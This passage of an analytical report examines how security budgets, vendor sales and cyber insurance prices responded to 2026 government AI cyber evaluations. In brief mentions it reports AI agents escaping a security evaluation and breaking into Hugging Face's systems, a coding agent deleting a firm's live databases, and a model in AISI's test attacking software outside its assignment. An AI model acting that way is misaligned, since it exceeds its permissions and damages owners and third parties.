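Other surveys give different impressions. BCG reported that over 80% of security leaders were still raising budgets into 2027. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) found average growth of 5%, the same as IANS, and 58% of its respondents said their budgets were insufficient for AI-related risks. Retailers and hospitality companies had planned increases before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to a benchmark by their security association, RH-ISAC. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* described the benchmark the day before the announcement.

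| Survey | Who ran it | Who answered | Budget result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | An advisory firm and a recruiter | 500 US security executives | Up 5% on average; median flat |
| BCG | A consultancy | About 300 security leaders worldwide | Over 80% still raising budgets into 2027 |
| ISG | A consultancy | Companies of unspecified size | Up 5% on average |
| RH-ISAC | An industry association | Security chiefs in retail and hospitality | More than half expected an increase in 2026 |

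Most of these organisations sell services to security departments, and security chiefs have a reason to say they need more money. BCG's figure may be high partly because its survey asked about 2027. Many companies set their 2026 budgets before April, so the budgets they approve for 2027 will be a better test of their reaction than the 2026 figures.

### Forecasts before and after April

Gartner, a research company, forecasts worldwide security spending every quarter, so its forecasts can be compared across the spring. In September 2025, its analysts expected spending to grow 11.6% in 2026, excluding exchange-rate effects (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, *Forecast*, 2025). By March 2026 the figure was 12.2%, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $246.2B Security Forecast shows 10 categories growing 2x to 3x* (2026).

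In June, Gartner's first forecast after the Mythos announcement raised expected growth in security spending to 12.7%. Gartner had also changed what it counted, so the increase may not be only a reaction to the news. The June forecast included spending on "securing AI" for the first time, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $248.9B security forecast makes securing AI the only segment accelerating* (2026). This category covers tools that protect a company's own AI systems and control how employees use them.

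Gartner (2026) put that spending at $2.8 billion in 2026, up 83%, which implies about $1.5 billion in 2025. The rest of the market was worth about $216 billion in 2025. If it grew by 12.2%, as Gartner had expected in March, then

*growth including the new category = (0.122 × 216 + 1.3) ÷ (216 + 1.5) ≈ 12.7%*

The new category therefore accounts for the whole increase in the growth rate. Similarly, Gartner added $19.5 billion to its total forecast for 2030 while slightly cutting the combined forecast for everything except the category that includes securing AI.

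In September, Gartner kept its 12.7% growth forecast for 2026. According to Software Strategies Blog, it raised the growth rate of only one business category, firewall equipment, because of the need for new encryption that quantum computers can't break. Gartner also expected total growth to slow to 11.2% in 2027. It evidently did not expect the spring's results to cause a general rise in security spending, though it may have missed a change in its customers' plans.

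### New tools, old budgets and faster repairs

Companies changed what they bought. In the IANS survey, 69% of security chiefs named AI as a priority for new spending, and software's share of the budget rose from 29% to 35%. If those shares apply to a total that grew by 5%, software spending rose by about 27% while spending on everything else fell by about 4%. This calculation is rough because the two surveys may have covered different companies. Staff still accounted for a slightly larger share of the budget than software, and 69% of the security chiefs did not expect AI to reduce their headcount.

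Some spending that companies label "AI" is not new. Gartner uses the term "AI-amplified security" for products such as firewalls and endpoint protection that now include AI features. It estimates this market at $49 billion in 2026, about a fifth of all security spending, but most of that money would have gone to security products anyway. For example, a company that gets an AI assistant when it renews its antivirus contract isn't necessarily responding to a threat.

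The label also covers two different problems. Spending on securing AI protects a company's own chatbots and agents, while AISI's range tests concern outsiders who use AI to break in. Holmes reported in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies had significantly raised planned spending on both monitoring their employees' AI use and finding software flaws with AI. Finding flaws is much closer to what the spring's tests measured.

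In contrast, Chris Schueler, who runs the security provider Cyderes, said he had asked every security chief he met over three months about their budget for securing AI, and that "not one" had received extra money (Alspach, 2026, *Cyderes CEO*). Schueler sells security services and was speaking of people he knew, but his account fits the IANS finding that most budgets were flat. Gary Brickhouse, the security chief at the reseller GuidePoint, expected more money from 2027 (Alspach, 2026, *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027*).

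Companies can buy software more easily than they can speed up patching. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner's analysts think the main obstacle to faster patching is testing and managing changes, rather than the capacity to install patches. They propose that companies set a maximum time they will tolerate each exposure, instead of ordering staff to patch everything immediately. A company that follows this advice may find it useful to pay for a test copy of its main systems and for staff with the authority to approve changes at weekends.

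The best-measured change in defenders' behaviour came from access to Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, with Chinese technology firms that could not use the model. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though they had many more to fix.

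Disclosures by Glasswing firms had already nearly doubled in March, when the launch partners were using the model. AISI's published evaluation can't have caused that rise, because neither AISI nor Anthropic had yet published anything about the model. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, so some of the extra defensive work would not show up as higher spending in participants' budgets.

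Mosk found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share is better evidence that defenders found extra flaws before attackers did than that attacks became rarer. The study doesn't show whether customers installed the firms' patches. Each new patch adds work, so customers with flat budgets may fall further behind on patching.

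### Large banks and small firms

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that cyber risks "went up 10-fold after Mythos", according to International Business Times' *JPMorgan's Dimon Warns That Anthropic's New Models Mean Cybersecurity Risks Have Skyrocketed* (2026). Sellers (2026) pointed out in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that cyber insurance prices were still falling at the time.

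Even if Dimon's figure were exact, it would not justify a tenfold increase in budget. In the $10 million example, a tenfold rise in *L* raises the best spend a little under fourfold, from $347,000 to $1.31 million. No survey shows average increases close to fourfold. But JPMorgan is far from average, and a remark in an interview is weak evidence of how much the bank thinks its expected loss has risen.

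In November, JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon compared using frontier AI for cyber defence to buying fire extinguishers from arsonists, and linked it to higher protection costs, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (2026). Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026) reported that the Financial Times saw the comment as a sign of wider frustration among major banks over these costs. This suggests that large banks are paying more, but not how much more. Supervisors had also been urging them to strengthen their defences since April.

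Small firms have far less room to respond. IANS put the typical annual security budget at about $1 million for companies with revenue of $100 million or less, and at more than $30 million for those with revenue above $10 billion. A 5% increase would add $50,000 to the smaller budget, probably too little to hire an experienced security specialist, and about $1.5 million to the larger one. Small firms would also find a big increase harder to justify, because a company with $100 million in revenue already spends about 1% of it on security, compared with about 0.3% for a company with $10 billion.

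The budget surveys cover the smallest firms least well, because the respondents are security executives and many small firms don't employ one. The surveys would therefore hardly show it if small firms ignored the spring results completely. These firms' networks are also the most likely to resemble AISI's undefended range.

### Security companies' sales

Security companies' sales help check what their customers say about spending. Software Strategies Blog compared the latest quarterly results of 17 listed companies, published between August and November 2026, and found median revenue growth of 17.3%. This is much faster than the 5% growth in budgets, but part of the difference comes from the shift from other spending to software, and part from acquisitions. Palo Alto Networks' 34% growth, for example, includes CyberArk, which it bought in February.

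Gartner's series of listed security companies grew by 17.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest rate in three years. But the recovery began well before Mythos Preview. Growth was lowest at the end of 2024, at 10.9%, and exceeded 14% in every quarter after that. Gartner expected growth to slow again in the second half of 2026.

Orders may show a reaction sooner than revenue, because companies that sell subscriptions spread the revenue over the life of each contract. Forward-looking measures, such as billings or contracted future revenue, grew faster than revenue at ten of the 16 companies that reported one. This is mildly encouraging for the sellers, though the measures differ and a large order can have many causes. For example, Fortinet's product revenue rose 37% in a year when Gartner attributed firewall growth to demand from AI data centres and higher memory costs that sellers passed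 on.

Specialists in finding and patching flaws did not do especially well, which suggests that companies did not respond mainly by hurrying to do that work. Gartner expected spending on vulnerability management to grow 15.7% in 2026, but revenue rose 11% at Qualys and 9.5% at Tenable, and fell 2.5% at Rapid7. Customers may have bought the same functions from larger companies such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Billings at Qualys grew 14%, so some increase in revenue may still be coming.

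### The reasons companies gave

Companies and analysts mostly attributed their concern to particular AI models, real incidents or their own finances. Dimon named Mythos, and Gartner's analysts named Mythos and tools from OpenAI and Microsoft. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026), written for the venture capital firm a16z about security chiefs' plans for 2027, opens with an incident in summer 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

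Ordinary attacks gave companies another reason to spend. In the breaches covered by its 2026 report, Verizon found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of cases and through stolen passwords or other credentials in 13%, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025. A security chief could use those figures to justify a larger patching budget without referring to AI.

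None of these surveys or statements gives AISI, CAISI or the NCSC as a reason for spending. The clearest official attempt to use a test to influence companies came from the British government. Clyde & Co reports that two departments cited AISI's evaluation of Mythos in an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats. The letter could have influenced boards, but it also named Anthropic's model, so even a company that acted on it might not know whether the evaluation or the model itself had persuaded it.

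Annual reports and stock exchange filings would be better evidence of the influence of government tests than budget surveys. A researcher could count how many companies cite AISI, CAISI or the NCSC, and how many cite only Anthropic or OpenAI. Boilerplate about "rapidly advancing AI" would show very little. The most useful filings would connect the citation to a decision, such as a larger budget or a new deadline for fixing vulnerabilities.

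### How to isolate the effect of a government test

An event study of share prices, like the one on the 2009 bank stress test, could show whether investors expected an AI test to change spending. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) sets out what the method needs, including listed companies, a public date and a period short enough to contain no other important news. There appears to be no published event study of the spring 2026 AI tests.

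April 2026 is a poor choice for measuring how investors reacted to AISI's evaluation, because Anthropic's announcement, reports of the American bank meeting and a British minister's account of AISI's main finding all came out in the week before AISI published it. AISI published the evaluation on a Monday, so a window of three trading days around that date would start on the previous Friday, when investors were still absorbing the earlier news.

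GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model, allows a clearer comparison because its developer issued a warning in August, a month before CAISI's judgement. A researcher could measure abnormal returns around each date separately. The returns would also depend on how much each announcement surprised investors, since those who believed the developer would have had little reason to react when CAISI agreed with it.

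Small effects would be hard to detect. Suppose the three-day abnormal returns of 17 security companies have a standard deviation of 3%. If the returns were independent, their average would have a standard error of 3% ÷ √17, or about 0.7%, so a researcher could not reliably distinguish an effect below about 1.5% from chance. Security shares tend to move together, which raises that threshold.

The direction of a change in a security company's share price is also ambiguous, and the change doesn't measure how much customers spent. After a frightening test result, the shares could rise because investors expect customers to buy more protection, or fall because the same AI model might replace the company's product.

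An experiment could measure the effect on spending plans more directly. A researcher could randomly divide several hundred security chiefs into two groups, show one group only the developer's announcement of a new model, and show the other both the announcement and the government's evaluation. Then

*effect of the government test = planned increase after seeing both − planned increase after seeing the announcement alone*

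If the two groups planned average increases of 6% and 5%, the test would have added one percentage point. The effect could also be negative, because a company that has defenders could be reassured to read that the simulated network in an evaluation such as AISI's had none. The researcher would need to check a year later whether the boards had approved the money.

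## Cyber insurance prices and policy terms through 2026

Cyber insurance got cheaper in most of the world in 2026, both before and after the spring test results. The last big price rise followed a wave of claims. A higher threat may still raise costs for a company with a flat security budget, because its insurer can charge more at the next renewal.

### From the ransomware years to the soft market

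Ransomware locks a company's files until the company pays. As claims from these attacks grew, insurers raised cyber insurance prices sharply in 2020 and 2021, according to S&P Global, and worldwide prices began falling only in the third quarter of 2023. Weiss cites an estimate that annual insured losses rose from $500 million in 2019 to between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025, but he doesn't say how much of that growth came before the price rise.

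Underwriters in those years could see the losses in their own accounts. An underwriter who raises prices because of a capability evaluation has to do so before the claims arrive and explain the increase to customers who have seen no change. Insurers were slow to raise prices even after NotPetya had cost them billions.

Cyber insurance losses in the United States have recently been rising while prices fall. The loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, according to the state regulators' annual review, as reported in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). The regulators called this "the inverse of the 2021 hard market". Christopher Graham of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' finances, likewise said in Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had raised prices immediately, but this time they were still falling.

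Loss ratios can rise because prices fall, even if attacks aren't getting worse. If an insurer cuts prices by 5% and its claims stay the same, its loss ratio rises from 48.7% to 51.3% (48.7 ÷ 0.95). That 2.6-point rise is more than half of the increase that American insurers saw. These insurers reported 20% more claims in 2025 but had 33% more policies in force, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. The new policies may have been smaller than the old ones, which would make this comparison less reassuring.

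Premium totals are also hard to interpret. AM Best attributed most of the premium growth in 2025 to one insurer that moved a block of business from an offshore company to an American one, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026).

### Prices quarter by quarter

Brokers arrange cover with many insurers, so they can see how prices move across the market. Marsh, one of the largest, publishes a quarterly index that compares prices with a year earlier, so its quarterly figures can't be added together to get the annual change. A company that renewed in July 2026 at the average rate paid about 4% less than in July 2025.

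The figures below come from Marsh's *Global commercial insurance rates fall 5% in Q1 2026* (2026) and *Global commercial insurance rates fall 6% in Q2 2026* (2026), and from Hemenway's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026).

| Quarter | Cyber prices worldwide | Cyber prices in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | −7% | – |
| January to March 2026 | −5% | −2% |
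| April to June 2026 | −4% | −2% |
| July to September 2026 | −4% | No change |

The worldwide decline in prices had slowed from 7% to 5% by the end of March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the announcement cannot have started the slowdown. It might have helped end the fall in American prices. Hemenway reported that underwriters were looking harder at AI-related cyber risks, but also at dependence on suppliers, privacy and ransomware. The rising loss ratio would explain the end of the American decline at least as well.

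In the second quarter, cyber insurance prices fell by 14% in Marsh's region for India, the Middle East and Africa, but by only 2% in the United States. Local competition probably explains most of that difference, since insurers everywhere could read AISI's results.

Cyber insurance prices also fell in Britain, where AISI is based. Serena France-Hayhurst, who leads Marsh's UK cyber placements, told S&P Global in July that her retail colleagues were calling the market "a bit of a bloodbath". She said prices had fallen by 7% on average, and by 19% for companies with revenue between £1 billion and £5 billion.

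Marsh's index leans towards larger accounts (Carrier Management, 2026), so it is a poor guide to what insurers charge the small, weakly defended firms that most resemble the network in AISI's range test.

Graham said that the decline in prices was accelerating, but Marsh's figures for 2026 show it slowing. Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, suggested in September that the American soft market might be near its floor, because loss ratios were rising and buyers had to work harder for each reduction. By December S&P Global Ratings expected possible American increases in the second half of 2027, while European insurers remained under pressure, according to Rosanes (2026), in *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*. (Thirteen quarters matches Marsh's worldwide count. The American regulators had counted eight straight falls by March 2026.)

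Many insurers renew their reinsurance on 1 January. If reinsurers charged much more for 2027, insurers would probably pass on part of the cost, but reinsurance terms in 2026 favoured buyers. Hemenway listed these terms among the reasons prices were falling across commercial insurance. Willard (2026), in *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*, reported S&P's view that reinsurers had ample capacity for cyber risk. That left little need for insurance-linked securities, through which investors take on an insurer's catastrophe losses in return for interest. If reinsurers pulled back, these investors could replace some of the lost capacity and limit the price rise.

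### Why a test result moves a premium slowly

An actuary who finds AISI's results convincing would not normally discard the insurer's claims record. Actuaries blend past claims with other information, and give the insurer's own record a weight called its credibility:

*Z = n ÷ (n + K)*

*estimate = Z × own claim rate + (1 − Z) × outside estimate*

Here *n* is the amount of experience the insurer has, such as the number of policies multiplied by the years it has insured them. *K* is the random variation in one policy's claims divided by the variation in true claim rates between portfolios. When *K* is large, random variation makes real differences between portfolios hard to detect, so the insurer needs more experience before it should give its own record much weight.

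If an insurer's customers have had a 2% yearly chance of a claim, the variance for one policy is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If true claim rates at comparable insurers have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, their variance is 0.007² = 0.000049, and *K* is 0.0196 ÷ 0.000049 = 400. With 1,600 policy-years of experience, the insurer's own record gets a weight of 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 400) = 80%.

Suppose that after the spring tests the actuary's forward-looking estimate is 4%. It gets the other 20%:

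*0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%*

At £200,000 a claim, the expected loss rises from £4,000 to £4,800. The premium on the £8,000 example policy would rise to £8,800 if other costs stayed the same, or to £9,600 if the insurer kept a 50% loss ratio. An actuary who thinks the threat has doubled would therefore recommend an increase of only 10% to 20%.

An insurer with 15,600 policy-years would give its own record a weight of 97.5% and estimate 2.05%, while a newcomer with 100 policy-years would estimate 3.6%. The insurers with the most customers are therefore the least likely to change their prices because of a government test, unless an actuary overrides the formula.

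The blended estimate also rises slowly if the pessimistic view is right. Suppose the first insurer has 320 customers and the true chance of a claim has doubled. Over the next year it receives about 13 claims instead of the usual six or seven. Adding that year to its record raises its own claim rate to 2.3% and the blended estimate to 2.6%, still far below the true 4%.

The formula assumes that past and future claims come from much the same process, which critics of historical pricing dispute. One remedy is to give older years less weight. If the insurer's 1,600 policy-years were spread evenly over five years and each year counts half as much as the next, *n* drops to 620 and the blended estimate becomes 2.8%. But this makes the price more sensitive to luck, because one unusually good or bad recent year counts for more.

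The 4% is uncertain because an actuary has to guess about attackers and their targets to turn a range result into a chance of a claim. Two actuaries who fully trusted the same test could therefore reach very different forward-looking estimates.

### Annual policies, rate filings and rivals

An insurer that decided to raise its prices on the day of a test could do so only as its policies renewed. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, about half of the cover it provides in the next 12 months is still at old prices. If claims doubled at once and the insurer doubled the price of every renewal, its losses would double but its premium income for the year would rise by only half, so a 50% loss ratio would become 67%. According to Hemenway, buyers in the third quarter of 2026 could often get long-term agreements, which delay price rises further.

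In the United States, state-licensed insurers usually have to file their rates with the state's regulator. Some states approve a rate change before the insurer can use it, while others review it afterwards. An actuary can defend a filing more easily with several years of claims than with the results of an AI model's ten attempts to attack a simulated network.

Surplus lines insurers, which can cover risks that licensed insurers don't want, have more freedom to set prices. They could therefore react to a test sooner, though they face the same competition. Foreign surplus lines insurers wrote about $2 billion of the $9.46 billion American cyber market in 2025, based on totals Hinton reported.

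A competitor's price can matter more than an insurer's own calculation. If the actuary recommends £9,600 but a competitor offers the customer £7,680, the insurer may match the offer. With an expected loss of £4,800, its loss ratio would be 62.5%, slightly above the usual range. It might accept that for a year to keep a customer who also buys other insurance. If enough insurers do this, prices fall even though each has privately raised its estimate of the risk.

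Some claims also take years to settle. Risk & Insurance reported AM Best's finding that American claims were shifting towards complex third-party incidents, in which customers or others seek compensation. If AI-assisted attacks lead to more lawsuits, insurers setting prices for 2028 may not yet have data on the full cost of a 2026 attack.

### How accumulation risk raises the capital charge

Credibility weighting helps estimate the average yearly loss, but an insurer also needs capital to survive a very bad year. British and European rules set an insurer's basic capital requirement at enough to survive a loss with a one in 200 chance of happening in a year. AI could raise that amount without changing the average loss.

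In the invented example below, an insurer has 1,000 policies and each claim costs £200,000. In the first case, all claims are independent. In the second, ordinary claims are slightly rarer, but an attack on a shared technology provider has a 1% chance each year of causing 200 claims at once.

| | Independent claims | Shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ordinary claims | 20 | 18 |
| Expected claims from the shared attack | 0 | 1% × 200 = 2 |
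| Expected loss per policy | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Loss in a one in 200 year | £6.4 million | £43.6 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | £2.4 million | £39.6 million |
| Capital charge per policy, at 10% a year | £240 | £3,960 |

If other expenses are £3,760 a policy, the premium is £8,000 in the independent case and £11,720 in the other. It rises by nearly half although the average loss hasn't changed.

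These figures exaggerate the effect for a large insurer. A year with a huge cyber attack is unlikely to also have a huge hurricane, so the same capital can protect against both. Reinsurance also covers part of the worst losses. The charge for capital depends on the return investors require. If plentiful capital pushed that return from 10% to 6%, the premium in the shared-provider case would drop to about £10,140, so premiums in a soft market can understate accumulation risk considerably.

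A weakness of the one in 200 measure is that a small change in an expert's opinion about AI could change the required capital greatly or not at all, depending on the previous estimate. If the shared attack had a 0.4% chance, it would be rarer than one in 200 and would barely affect the required capital, which would be about £3 million. At 0.6%, the requirement would jump to about £39 million, although the expected loss would rise by only £80 a policy. Many insurers also look at the average loss beyond the threshold, which changes more smoothly.

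AISI's range tests reveal little about the risk of one event causing losses at many insured companies, because the model attacks one network at a time. Tests of whether a model can exploit flaws in widely used software are more relevant to this accumulation risk, as is Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Tristan Fletcher, who runs the insurance technology firm ChAI Protect, told Insurance Times that AI could make losses "cluster rather than diversify" when companies share software or suppliers.

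Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran its Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test in 2026 and published the results on 24 November. In *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026), Lloyd's welcomed the results as evidence of its market's resilience. The results are reassuring about cyber accumulation only if the scenario included a large cyber event. An insurer can survive a severe storm and a fall in share prices and still have too many customers who depend on one cloud provider.

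### What insurers and actuaries make of the threat

Tracey-Lee Kus, chief executive of Aon's Global Broking Centre, told a conference in April 2026 that the current approach to cyber insurance pricing is "not working", according to Insurance Times. She said prices rest on past claims, annual policies and an assumption that insurers have time to observe and respond. She argued that AI had cut the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from months to minutes, so past claim rates were no longer enough to predict future ones.

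Kus is right that a sudden change in the threat would make old claims a poor guide to future losses, but her timescale is less convincing. CISA's figures from 2021 show that attackers were already using many of the flaws they exploited by the day those flaws were disclosed. Insurers' recent claims therefore include plenty of fast attacks, but not attacks on the much larger number of flaws that AI might make worth attacking.

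Weiss was more cautious in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine. He thought actuaries might revisit claim rates, both in general and in their catastrophe models, especially where many customers rely on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. He also expected measures of a customer's vulnerability and resilience to matter more in pricing. This would raise prices for weakly defended companies but not for everyone.

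Weiss also gave the sceptics' evidence. Some security experts thought skilled users of earlier models could already find many of the same flaws. XBOW, a security company that Anthropic invited to test Mythos Preview, judged it significantly better than its predecessors at finding exploitable flaws in websites, but the gap narrowed with larger computing budgets, particularly between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If the sceptics are right, part of the increase in risk came before April 2026, and some of it should already appear in the claims data.

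Insurers mostly replied that prices were still high enough. France-Hayhurst told S&P Global that prices remained above pre-2019 levels and that British claims were "relatively benign". David Warr of QBE was seeing more claims but was comfortable with prices. He expected the market to respond if claims kept rising, and expected any price increases to depend on the customer and its industry. Vanessa Leemans said AXA XL turned down business when the price was too low.

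Christopher Burgess, who runs Markel's international cyber business, said AI had so far affected claims mainly through better phishing emails and deepfakes. He said of mass claims from AI agents that find and exploit flaws, "We haven't necessarily seen it so much yet." These insurers were speaking at a conference of risk managers, who buy their policies, and had little reason to sound worried about their own prices. Still, their position follows ordinary actuarial practice, which gives a new threat limited weight until it produces claims.

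Insurers may also see more claims because their customers have become careless. Jason Hart of the cyber insurer CFC told Insurance Times that companies developing software quickly with AI were leaving more network ports open, which gives attackers more ways in. Insurers can already detect open ports with scans, whichever AI model an attacker later uses.

None of these underwriters and brokers cited an AISI or CAISI result as a reason for a price. The clearest published actuarial use of such a result is Weiss's article, which graphed AISI's range results for actuaries. No insurer appears to have published a pricing or catastrophe model that uses AISI or CAISI results, though an insurer could use them privately and would have good commercial reasons not to tell its competitors.

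Insurers took notice of Mythos Preview itself. Tom Draper of Coalition told S&P Global that insurers recognised a need to scan customers as thoroughly as attackers would when deciding whom to insure. Fletcher thought the seriousness with which banks and regulators were treating the model was the strongest evidence of a real change. But American officials called in the banks on the day of Anthropic's announcement, before AISI had published anything. An insurer that treats the concern of banks and regulators as independent confirmation may therefore be counting Anthropic's own claim twice.

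### Lower prices for broader cover

Price indices understate how much cheaper insurance became, because policies also improved. Burgess described cyber cover as "broader than ever". In the third quarter of 2026, commercial buyers could generally get higher limits and lower deductibles (the part of each loss the customer pays), according to Hemenway.

For example, suppose a policy's price falls by 4% and its deductible falls from £50,000 to £25,000. On a £200,000 claim, the insurer now pays £175,000 instead of £150,000, about 17% more. The price per pound of expected claims has fallen by nearly 18%, but the index would show a fall of only 4%.

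Insurers also added cover in response to real attacks. In 2025 an attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for over a month, and many small suppliers could not sell to the company. Insurers then created products to cover suppliers' lost profits in similar cases, Burgess said. The attack did not raise cyber insurance prices, partly because some victims of the year's big incidents had little or no insurance, and insurers rarely raise prices for losses they did not pay.

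Insurers can reduce their exposure to a threat by excluding it or setting a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss within the policy. A policy with a £5 million limit might pay no more than £500,000 for an outage at a cloud provider. Insurers can also pay less when a customer leaves old flaws unpatched, as some already did before 2026. Such terms cut the insurer's accumulation risk without raising the premium, so a company that compares only premiums could wrongly think its position had improved.

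### Exclusions for AI, and who is affected

The best-known AI exclusions have little to do with the attacks that AISI's range simulates. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). General liability policies cover these harms. A company would normally claim on its cyber policy if a criminal used an AI model to break into its systems.

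Timing also rules out the spring tests as the cause, because Verisk had publicly described the exclusions in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview was announced. Interest in them did grow in 2026. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them.

The fullest study of such filings is RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson published on 16 September 2026. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they examined insurers' filings with American state regulators, along with databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses and others expressly cover them, but most have policies that do neither.

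Berkley filed a very broad exclusion for specialist policies, which applies to almost any use or development of AI, including what a company tells investors about it. Munich Re, in contrast, insures companies against poor performance, invented answers and biased results from AI models. In late 2024, AXA XL added cover for companies that build their own AI applications, which includes attackers tampering with their training data. Coalition changed its cyber policy in March 2024 to confirm that it covers security failures involving AI and fraudulent payments prompted by deepfakes.

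When insurers neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, whether a claim is covered depends on policy wording written before the problem arose. RAND concluded that this silence keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely. A company might win such a dispute, but it could wait years for money it needs immediately.

RAND inferred the size of the silent group by elimination, and it had no data on how many insurers had adopted Verisk's exclusions. The filings it studied came from state-licensed insurers, so they give an incomplete picture of surplus lines and Lloyd's. RAND found no standalone AI policies in the licensed market, although specialists such as Armilla and AIUC were selling them elsewhere.

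The law firm Fenwick warned clients that insurers were narrowing AI cover at 2026 renewals through definitions, application questions and revised standard wording, often without an obvious exclusion. But Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* noted that liability insurers facing falling prices were reluctant to exclude risks that competitors would cover.

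The industry has faced a similar problem with cyber attacks, known as silent cyber. Insurers sometimes had to pay for attacks under property and liability policies written before such attacks were common. Lloyd's told its underwriters in 2019 to state clearly whether each policy covered cyber losses, and insurers took several years to change their wording. Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, reported concern at the rating agency Moody's that silent cyber losses were gradually returning to policies whose prices didn't allow for them. If so, the cyber rate index leaves out part of what attacks cost insurers.

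In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that insurance that explicitly covers AI will grow as cyber insurance did. They overstate the size of the American cyber market, putting it at $16.6 billion when regulators put it at $9.46 billion. The growth of cyber insurance is still a reasonable precedent, though it took two decades and included a painful correction. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is more worried and proposes government measures to help an AI insurance market develop.

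### Damage by a customer's own AI agents

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted live databases at PocketOS Software (Salangsang, 2026, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*). No outsider had broken in. Whether a cyber policy pays for such a loss may depend on whether it covers accidental system failures as well as malicious attacks.

By August, insurers were working out whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of an attacker and who is liable for what it does, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that these systems don't fit neatly into existing cyber or liability insurance, and proposes distinguishing them by how much autonomy and authority their owners give them. For example, an agent that can only suggest changes to a database is a much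 smaller risk than one that can delete it.

CyberCube, a company that builds risk models for insurers, published a framework for these losses in September. It divides AI events into six families:

- disputes over training data, privacy and regulation
- false or harmful output that a person acts on
- bad decisions by automated systems
- physical damage and injury
- malicious uses of AI, such as deepfake fraud
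- failures of shared models and suppliers

CyberCube's grid lists these families against 11 types of insurance policy and leaves every square blank for insurers to mark as covered, excluded or unclear, according to Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*. The answers differ between insurers, so a grid filled in by CyberCube would have been wrong for many of them. An insurer that fills it in honestly could find that one event would trigger several of its policies at once.

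The framework also shows a gap in coverage when a company's AI harms only the company itself. If an agent destroys its owner's records, there may be no policy that covers the cost of recovery, although liability insurance may pay if the agent damages a customer's systems.

CyberCube doubts that insurers can judge these risks from outside. A scan can detect that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but not what the company uses it for, what Claude can connect to or who supervises it. Questionnaires go out of date quickly, and even honest answers may be wrong. CyberCube recommends frequent observation from inside the company, with the company's consent. CyberCube sells analysis to insurers, so it benefits if they want more data. But the limit it describes is real, and many cyber insurers still rely on external scans and questionnaires.

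AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra could be more useful to an underwriter than the range results. The model often attacked software outside its assignment, and one extra line of instructions greatly reduced this. An insurer could ask applicants whether they give their agents explicit limits, and whether technical controls enforce those limits when an agent ignores them. Applicants can answer these questions and correct any weaknesses, which they can't do for a question about what share of criminals use a particular model.

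## Whether companies and insurers overreacted or underreacted

Most companies kept their security budgets roughly flat after the spring tests, and insurers mostly waited for claims before charging more. By December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, there was enough evidence of real attacks to begin checking whether they were right. The attack data are fairly good, but the claims data are poor because insurers take months or years to learn the full cost of a year's claims.

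### How many flaws attackers used

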